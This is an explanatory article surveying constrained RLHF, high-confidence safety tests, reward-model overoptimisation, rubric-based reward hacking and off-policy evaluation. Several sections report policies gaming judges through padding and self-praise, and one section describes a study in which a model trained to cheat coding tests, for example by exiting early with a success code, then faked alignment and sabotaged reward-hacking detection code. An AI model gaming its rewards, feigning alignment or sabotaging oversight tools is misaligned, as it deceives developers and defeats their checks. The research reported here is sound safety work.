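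In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used the same method to try to prevent overoptimisation. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as informing or asking. The team estimated true quality by averaging other automatic text measures. When they trained on either reward alone, this quality score rose and then fell. They called the reward value at which quality peaked a *proxy point*. They then used the proxy points as limits, training the policy to stay as close as possible to the original model while each reward reached its proxy point.

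Two versions of this method, one requiring each reward to reach at least its proxy point and one requiring it to match the point exactly, scored higher than training on a fixed weighted sum. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the fixed weights were the best from ten trial runs and finding the proxy points also took ten runs. Setting the limits 10% higher or lower gave worse results. Constraints don't help in every form. A third version, which maximised the weighted sum but capped each reward, did less well, probably because its training was less stable. Finding the proxy points requires some access to true quality, so a company would have to collect fresh human ratings during training. The evidence so far comes from one small model and automatic measures.

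Neither method establishes that the finished model meets its limits. Training adjusts the multiplier using noisy batch averages, and the convergence theory that Moskovitz and colleagues cite covers the average of the successive policies, but a developer would release the last one.

### High-confidence RLHF, step by step

HC-RLHF, the method in the June 2025 paper by Chittepu and colleagues, adds a test that the finished model has to pass.

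1. Separate models. A reward model learns from comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model from comparisons of harm. Both use the log-odds formula of ordinary RLHF.
2. Split data. The algorithm sets aside some of the prompts for the safety test and doesn't use them in training.
3. Pessimistic training. The policy maximises the learned reward, with the usual KL penalty, under the constraint
$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[c] + K\,\hat{S}[c] \le \tau$$
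where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}[c]$ and $\hat{S}[c]$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs in recent replies, $\tau$ is the limit and $K$ is a safety margin.
4. Safety test. The trained policy answers the $m$ prompts set aside, and the cost model scores the replies. From their mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, the algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on the true average cost,
$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$
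where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution.
5. Decision. If $U \le \tau$, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the existing model.

The training margin is much wider than the test margin. With $\delta = 0.1$ and 4,000 test prompts, the test adds about 0.02 standard deviations to the measured mean. The training margin is

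$$K = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}}{\sqrt m}$$

where $B$ is the number of replies in a training batch and the factors 4 and 2 are values that worked well in practice. If $B$ is 128, $K$ is about 0.5. With a standard deviation of ten points, training aims for an average cost some five points below the limit, while the test requires only 0.2 points. The excess is deliberate. Training compares a great many versions of the policy on the same prompts, so the winner's curse applies to the measured cost.

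The theorem states that the algorithm has at most a $\delta$ probability of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds $\tau$. This probability applies to repeated runs of the whole procedure. With $\delta = 0.1$, it doesn't mean that 90% of replies, or even 90% of released models, are safe. If training always produced unsafe models, up to one run in ten could still release one, and every released model would be unsafe.

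The same rule works for a count of harmful replies. Suppose a developer allows a harmful-reply rate of 0.35% and finds 30 harmful replies in a test of 10,000. The measured rate of 0.30% is under the limit, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.4%, so the model fails. It would have passed with 25 harmful replies or fewer. A model whose true rate is exactly 0.30% meets the requirement but would pass this test only about one time in five. A larger test makes this error less likely. With 120 harmful replies in 40,000, the measured rate is still 0.30%, but the upper bound falls just below 0.35%.

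A developer can't retrain and retest until a model passes. If ten unsafe models each have a 5% chance of passing on a fresh sample, there is a 40% chance that at least one will.

### What the HC-RLHF experiments found

Chittepu and colleagues trained three open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, on a public preference dataset that labels helpfulness and harm separately. They compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models for both.

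To check the guarantee, they ran the procedure 30 times on the smallest model with $\delta = 0.1$, resampling 1,000 training examples each time. No run returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were the permitted 10%, 30 independent runs would produce no failures only about 4% of the time, so this is decent evidence that the rate was lower. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

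A further experiment on LLaMA3.2-3B used 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the safety test, with limits on average cost of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF met the three loosest and missed −9 and −12. The paper cautions that these results come from a single trial at each limit.

HC-RLHF also seemed more helpful. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model used as a judge, compared the two LLaMA models' replies to 100 new prompts and rated HC-RLHF's more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30. It rated HC-RLHF's replies more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29, but with so few prompts, chance could plausibly explain that margin. The gain in helpfulness is odd, because tightening a constraint can't raise the highest average reward available. It may come from another difference between the training runs. For example, the original Safe RLHF used the optimisation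 algorithm PPO, while HC-RLHF uses a variant of REINFORCE.

HC-RLHF certifies an average cost, so the problem with policies C and D remains. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of cost instead. Ideally, when each policy's replies are ranked from mildest to worst, the new policy's cost is no higher than the reference policy's at any rank. The developer can put extra weight on the worst ranks. In training runs on Qwen2.5-3B with CVaR weights, the cost model rated 97% of replies safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference policy. But as with policy C, the better tail came with a worse average cost, which was higher than Safe RLHF's, and the CVaR policy's replies won less often when scored by the reward model. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR policy less harmful than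 Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. These figures varied by about seven points between training runs, so the difference is too small to count as an improvement.

### Algorithms that may return no solution

The safety test in HC-RLHF comes from Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, which appeared in *Science* in 2019. They called their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour, with values above zero meaning unacceptable, and a tolerated risk $\delta$. The designer must then build an algorithm $a$ that, given random data $D$, satisfies

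$$P\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The algorithm picks a candidate using one part of the data, tests it on the rest, and returns "no solution found" if the evidence is too weak. The user has to recognise bad behaviour but doesn't need to know which settings of the algorithm would prevent it.

In one demonstration, algorithms predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability.

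Another demonstration, closer to the problem of releasing a policy, involved choosing insulin doses before meals for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm used records from the existing policy to estimate how each alternative would perform, and returned the one with the best estimate. The reward already penalised low blood sugar, with particularly large penalties for dangerous levels, yet the algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm kept the existing policy until there was strong evidence that a new one wouldn't do this. It didn't make low blood sugar more common in any of 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. Thomas and colleagues present these results as proof of principle, and neither algorithm was meant for patients.

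### Could a correct reward replace the constraint?

Perhaps the penalty for low blood sugar in the diabetes example failed to prevent harm because it was too small. On this view, maximising a reward that weighted each harm correctly would strike the right balance without any constraint. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) restates a classical result that supports this view for convex problems, in which any mixture of two allowed solutions is also allowed and has a loss no higher than the same mixture of their losses. Under mild conditions, some fixed penalty weight makes the constrained solution also optimal for the penalised objective. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier, which Safe RLHF adjusts during training.

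Even then, the penalty may not single out the best policy that meets the limit. Suppose the developer can send each conversation at random to policy A or policy B, and allows one severe failure in 100,000 conversations. The best mixture sends one conversation in eleven to A, which meets the limit exactly and earns an average of 0.782. If the penalty is below 202 points per failure, A alone scores best but breaks the limit. If it is above 202, B alone scores best, with fewer failures than the limit allows but a lower average reward than the mixture. At exactly 202, every mixture scores the same. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, and Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which no penalty weight makes the constrained solution optimal.

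Finding a penalty weight that works takes a search, and the weight doesn't carry over to other models or uses, just as the break-even penalty for policy A rose with its average reward. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target, though a finer search might have found one that did. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for an adjustable multiplier, 15 came that close, with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came nearest the target. Thomas and colleagues add that a limit, unlike a penalty weight, has units the user understands, such as the gap in average error between men and women.

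This reply holds only if the requirement really is a limit. The penalty weight that reproduces a given limit changes with the model, but the harm from a severe failure doesn't, so a developer who can quantify that harm may still do better with a penalty. Someone also has to choose the limit, and 0.35% is no easier to justify than a penalty of 1,000 points. The advantage of a limit is mostly practical. Outsiders can check whether a model meets it, and a developer has to relax it openly, whereas lowering a penalty weight can look like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend penalties for preferences that a developer is willing to trade off, and constraints for requirements that are not negotiable.

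A low penalty on finite data also doesn't guarantee that a policy is safe. The policy can have a low penalty on the available records by luck and still do harm in new cases, as happened with the insulin doses. However, a constraint imposed during training has the same weakness. In the proof for HC-RLHF, the guarantee comes entirely from the safety test, and the pessimistic constraint only makes a policy more likely to pass. A developer could therefore train with a penalty, apply the same held-out test and get the same guarantee. The insulin experiment doesn't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the test, because the standard algorithm had neither.

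Some requirements can't be expressed as a penalty on each reply. Suppose that 99% of users get harmful replies at a rate of 0.1% and the remaining 1% at a rate of 5%. The overall rate is 0.149%, which is well under a limit of 0.35%, but the smaller group's rate is about fourteen times that limit. To protect every group, a developer needs a constraint for each and enough test prompts from each. A random test of 10,000 replies would include only about a hundred from the smaller group. Even if none of those were harmful, the 95% upper bound on the group's rate would be about 3%, still far above the limit.

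A requirement can also limit the number of severe failures on the worst day. One service might have ten severe failures every day, and another none for 99 days and a thousand on the hundredth, when a new way of misusing the model spreads. Their average rates are the same, so any fixed penalty per failure counts against them equally. A limit on the worst day distinguishes them, but testing it takes data from many days, because a sample of separate replies doesn't show which failures would happen on the same day.

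### What the guarantee covers

The t-test in HC-RLHF assumes that the average cost of a test sample is roughly normally distributed. This is reasonable for large samples unless a few enormous costs dominate the average. Suppose ordinary replies cost −1 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and one reply in 20,000 costs 100,000. The true average is about +4. A test of 4,000 replies has an 82% chance of containing no such reply. The upper bound would then be about −0.94, and the model would pass a limit of zero even though it is unsafe. The nominal risk of this error is 10%. Chittepu and colleagues also give a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any costs within a known range. Here it would add about 1,700 to the measured average, which would prevent the error but also stop any useful model from passing.

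Whichever bound is used, the guarantee applies to the cost model's scores. The same cost model is used for both training and testing, so the test can't detect overoptimisation of the learned cost. If the judge that counted 30 harmful replies in 10,000 had missed a third of the harmful ones, the true rate would be 0.45%. The zero point of the cost scale is also uncertain. Safe RLHF added training terms that pushed the costs of harmful replies up and those of harmless replies down. HC-RLHF omits these terms and learns only from comparisons, so the zero point of its cost is as arbitrary as that of a learned reward.

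The test also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as the test set contains, as the HC-RLHF paper acknowledges. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 0.1% of ordinary prompts and to 10% of prompts that use a certain trick. If the trick appears in 0.5% of test prompts, the overall rate is about 0.15%. Once users have shared the trick and it appears in 3% of prompts, the same model's rate is about 0.4%, which exceeds the limit of 0.35%.

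## Training experiments that push a learned reward too far

Researchers can produce overoptimisation on purpose by training a policy against a learned reward for longer than a developer would want to. Paying people to judge true quality throughout such a run is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI used a model instead. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from Ouyang and colleagues' work and treated its scores as true quality. This "gold" model chose the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those choices, then optimised policies against these models while the gold model scored the results.

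### Where true quality peaks

The team tried two ways of raising the learned reward. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy unchanged, but has it write $n$ replies to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With both methods the gold score rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted the gold scores best were

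$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the early gain and $\beta$ controls the later loss. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

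Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$. Quality then peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 replies per prompt. The gain there is 1.0, in units of one standard deviation of the gold scores. With 60,000 replies per prompt it is only 0.66. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Change in true quality |
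|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | +1.36 (the peak) |
| 25 | 5.00 | +0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10.00 | −1.51 |

A developer who tracked only the learned reward would have no reason to stop anywhere in this table.

The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and the formula then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

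Gao and colleagues think the fall in true quality comes mainly from replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to score them higher, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed errors in the reward can't explain the fall, because true quality would then keep rising with the score.

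Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Despite their difference in size, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at any given divergence. It acted much like stopping the run early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

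Collecting fresh comparisons during training may help more. If a run covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning adds $\beta d \log k$ to the quality. In the example above, four stages would raise quality at $d = 2.72$ from 1.36 to 3.24. This calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. The team didn't test it.

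Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for reply length did not remove the overoptimisation.

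### Rewards built from written criteria

Much of the work in 2026 concerns rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for each prompt. A judge model decides which criteria a reply meets, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, reproduce a 16-item rubric for a question about nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children. One criterion is that the reply gives the usual age range as 1 to 4 years. Another is that it contains the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Anyone can read such a list and see what the reward pays for, which is harder with a reward model that returns a single number.

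In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested how well rubrics hold up under training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they ran the same training once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the results but never supplied the reward. On replies from the original model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

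Every 25 training steps, the team gave the policy 300 test prompts and identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They then calculated the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

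The weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, so wrong credits were accumulating. Their share of new credit could also rise simply because genuine improvements became scarcer while the judge kept making its ordinary mistakes. Repeating the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters produced a similar rise of about 25 points.

HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors, showed the same split. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, still above its starting score. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

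The judges made fairly ordinary mistakes, giving credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, implied the required statement without making it, or merely dealt with the right general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same.

### When the scorer is right and the rubric is incomplete

With the strong judge, the panel broadly agreed that the medical policy had learned to meet more of the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel to compare its replies with the original model's, first with the rubric and then without it. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost ground:

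| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average reply had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. A policy can therefore earn most of the available reward by adding material, but each added claim increases the chance of an error. Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as correlational because they didn't retrain with a rebalanced rubric.

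Each of these comparisons changes only one thing, so they separate scoring errors from flaws in the rubric. The weak judge and the panel apply the same rubric to the same replies, so the difference between their scores measures scoring error. The panel also grades those replies without the rubric, and the difference between its two sets of grades measures what the rubric leaves out or weighs badly. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a better judge addresses scoring error but can't fully make up for the rubric's flaws, because even a perfect judge would keep rewarding long replies that meet the rubric's criteria. In both subjects, the strong judge still cut the loss in overall quality by at least half.

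The 78.4% figure depends partly on the instructions for grading without a rubric, which were to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate reply. These are reasonable criteria for medical advice, but they penalize what the training had encouraged. The effect was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the panel grading without a rubric preferred the original model on 57% of the prompts for which both gradings produced a winner. The overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

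### Which flaws a policy finds

In ordinary training, a judge may have many biases at once, and nobody knows when the policy begins to exploit any of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test bed with biases they planted themselves. The reward was a judge's ordinary score, plus 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were particular words, friendly closing phrases, praise of the reply's own quality, and a rigid three-part format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with one bias at a time, on instruction-following prompts from VerInstruct and medical prompts from HealthBench.

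| Planted bias | Exploited on VerInstruct from | Exploited on HealthBench from |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | step 116 | step 91 |
| Friendly closing phrases | not exploited | step 68 |
| Self-praise | step 478 | step 460 |
| Three-part format | step 301 | not exploited |

The starting points are approximate because they depend on the thresholds the team chose for the reward gap and the feature's frequency. For the VerInstruct format bias, reasonable thresholds give a starting point anywhere between steps 301 and 443.

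The policy found a bias sooner when good replies already tended to have the rewarded feature. Over the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high among successful replies as among unsuccessful ones, and self-praise was the last bias the policy exploited on either dataset. The odds were about equal for the three biases it exploited by step 116. This pattern is based on six runs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two unexploited features were too rare for the policy to discover, and that longer training might have uncovered them. If a policy doesn't exploit a bias during training, that is therefore only weak evidence that the judge lacks it.

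A policy that learned to exploit a bias in the reward could end up scoring lower than it did before training. Without a planted bias, training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the reward included a planted bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic scoring and concluded that how often a scorer errs matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% when all rewards were correct. Egashira and colleagues used a scorer that accepted any arithmetic answer containing the word "python", and accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct scorer. The policy did not exploit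 a similar flaw that worked only half the time. Developers usually report a scorer's overall accuracy, which doesn't distinguish errors the policy can learn to trigger from those it can't.

### Remedies and their measured effects

The method in *Rubric Dropout* hides a random part of the rubric at each training step. It scores all replies to a prompt on the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. Suppose two replies each lead the average by 4 points, one because of a single criterion worth 4 and the other because of four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both leads average 2 points, but the first is always 4 or 0 while the second is usually between 1 and 3. A trick that satisfies a single criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have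 shown that the method works this way.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, served as the gold judge on separate benchmarks with their own rubrics. The figures below are average gold scores, in per cent, late in training (steps 400 to 600).

| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
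|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science look more convincing than those in medicine. The team ran each setting only once, except the 4B medical setting with 50% dropout, which it repeated. The second run scored 23.1, about the same as with no dropout, so medical gains of one to three points may be noise. In a separate medical test, 60% dropout scored slightly lower than no dropout.

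Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The 8B science model without dropout peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the average late in training with dropout. Stopping at the peak helps more than dropout if a developer can occasionally check the model with a good judge. Developers can also do both, since peak scores were usually about the same or slightly higher with dropout.

Rubrics often contain several criteria that measure nearly the same thing. If three near-copies each have a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight, so the policy is usually still rewarded for the same trick. *Block dropout* removes similar criteria together, so all three are dropped half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of model and subject. POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the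 current replies, did worse than no intervention in the medical test (27.0 against 28.2).

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper way to decide when to stop training, which needs no calls to the panel. They give the policy the rubric, have it write replies, and compare how probable those replies are under the same policy with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. Across their four main runs, this measure closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). In medical runs trained with a weak judge, across three model sizes, stopping at the measure's best value lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 when stopping at the training judge's highest score.

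*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) argues that strong optimisation moves a policy towards the top-scoring replies, so the reward most needs to be accurate there, where it must distinguish excellent replies from good ones. The method improves the rubric itself by comparing strong and varied replies, finding what makes some better than others, and adding criteria that reward those qualities. Policies trained on the refined rubrics showed less overoptimisation. Unlike dropout, which only hides existing criteria, the method could also supply some of the missing criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues identified, if the comparisons include replies that are better because they are shorter or more accurate.

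### When reward hacking spreads to other conduct

In the experiments so far, reward hacking damaged the answers that the policy was learning to give. It can also change a model's behavior in other situations, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on programming tests, for example by training it further on documents that described them. One trick was to end the test program early with a code that signals success. They then trained the model in coding environments from Anthropic's own production runs, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable.

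The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. At about the same point in training, it also became more likely to misbehave in tests unrelated to the reward. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than it was. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

After ordinary RLHF on chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which it uses tools and takes many steps. A developer whose release criteria covered only conversations could have approved it for release.

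Three measures reduced the wider misconduct: stopping the cheating itself, using more varied prompts in safety training, and *inoculation prompting*. The last adds a line to the training prompt saying that exploiting the test is acceptable in this setting. It reduced the misconduct by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. A plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to act like the kind of system that breaks rules, while cheating with permission does not. Inoculation does not stop the reward hacking, so a developer would still have a model whose code passes tests without working.

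The experiment shows that this kind of spread is possible in realistic environments. It is a poor guide to how often the spread happens, because the team deliberately gave the model knowledge of the tricks and plenty of opportunities to use them.

### Model judges and small runs

The reward-model and rubric experiments measured true quality mainly by another model's judgement. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against pass-or-fail decisions by medical and science experts. On a measure that balances accuracy on passes and failures, where 100 is perfect, the panel members scored between 79 and 82. The strong training judge scored 80 in both subjects, so experts would not necessarily side with the panel when it disagreed with that judge. Some of the 15 to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected under the strong judge may have been correct. The weak judge scored 76 and 75, which supports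 the contrast between the two judges but not the exact size of the gap.

A fall in the gold score is better evidence than a gap between two judges. A gold judge that is always too strict will lower every score, but this alone can't make its scores fall while the training judge's scores rise. Such a fall could still happen if the gold judge gives low scores to the particular style into which the policy drifts. Different models may also miss the same faults, so the gold judge may not catch what the training judge misses. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out another source of error, the difference between what labellers choose and what people actually want.

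The runs were also small, and most were done only once. Each of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs took 16 processors about a day and a half, and the largest rubric-trained policy had 32 billion parameters. Repetition matters because the outcome can depend on chance. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Li and colleagues trained a model ten times against the same judge, and five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty replies that the judge accepted. Commercial developers train much larger models with several reward signals at once, so the step at which quality peaks and the size of a remedy's benefit will probably differ for their models. Gao and colleagues expected that their own curves might stop holding once models can deliberately manipulate the reward.

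## What logged data can show about a policy that has never been run

The developer of a running service has records of what the current policy did and what happened next. Off-policy evaluation uses those records to estimate how a different policy would have performed, without exposing anyone to it. This is attractive where testing a bad policy could hurt people, as in intensive care.

### Weighting each record

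The standard method, importance weighting, counts a record more heavily if the new policy was likelier than the old one to take the recorded action. Let $\pi_0$ be the old policy, which produced the records, and $\pi_1$ the new one. With $n$ records, each giving a situation $x_i$, an action $a_i$ and a reward $r_i$, the estimated value of the new policy is

$$\hat V(\pi_1) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_1(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

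Suppose 1,000 similar patients were randomly assigned to two drugs, 800 to drug A and 200 to drug B. The survival rate was 70% on A and 80% on B. A new policy would give A to 20% of patients and B to 80%, so each A record gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and each B record gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is 78%, which is the average of 70% and 80% in the new policy's proportions.

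This works only if the old policy sometimes took each action that the new policy would take. If nobody had received drug B, the records would contain no outcomes for it, and no weighting could supply them. The developer also needs to know the old policy's probabilities or estimate them well.

Uneven weights make the data less informative than their number suggests. The effective sample size measures the loss:

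$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the drug example it is 308, so the 1,000 records are worth about as much as 308 collected under the new policy.

The loss is far greater when a policy makes a series of decisions, because the weights for the steps multiply. If the new policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same situation, a record counts only if the old policy made the same choice at every step. The table shows how many of 100,000 records would match, if agreement at one step is independent of agreement at the others.

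| Agreement at each step | 1 step | 10 steps | 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90,000 | 34,868 | 15,009 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 98 | 0.4 |

With 98 matching records and a survival rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

A chatbot's reply is also a series of choices, one per token. Suppose that at each token the old model picks between two options equally often, while the new model picks one 60% of the time and the other 40%. If replies are 200 tokens long, 100,000 records have an effective sample size of about 39, even though the models differ only slightly at each token.

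Developers can make the estimates steadier, at a price. Clipping caps the largest weights, but it also biases the estimate by undercounting the actions that the new policy favours most. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which reduces the noise but introduces a bias in finite samples. A doubly robust estimate starts from a model $m$ that predicts the reward for any action, then corrects it with the records that match. For a deterministic policy, the score for one record is

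$$m(x_i,\pi_1(x_i)) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_i=\pi_1(x_i)\}}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\left(r_i - m(x_i,a_i)\right)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the recorded action matches the new policy's choice and 0 otherwise. Where nothing matches, only the model's prediction remains, and Bastani and colleagues showed how badly such predictions can mislead.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Intensive-care doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels, but they vary widely in how much of each they give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a policy that recommends a dose of both every four hours, developed on the records of 17,083 intensive-care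 admissions at a Boston hospital. The researchers grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and doses into 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

The team built 500 versions of the policy and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest 95% lower confidence bound on records not used to train it. It then tested this version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

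The second set of hospitals makes it unlikely that the result was just a lucky pick among 500 versions. It offers less protection against errors that affect both sets of records, which could come from the weights. The weights depend on how likely a doctor was to choose a given dose, which hospitals don't record, so the team had to estimate it. When the team held the AI policy fixed and estimated the doctors' behaviour in 500 different ways, the AI policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound only 66.4% of the time. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018), which also used sepsis data, calls estimates of a policy's value "critically dependent" on how well the modelled probabilities match the real ones.

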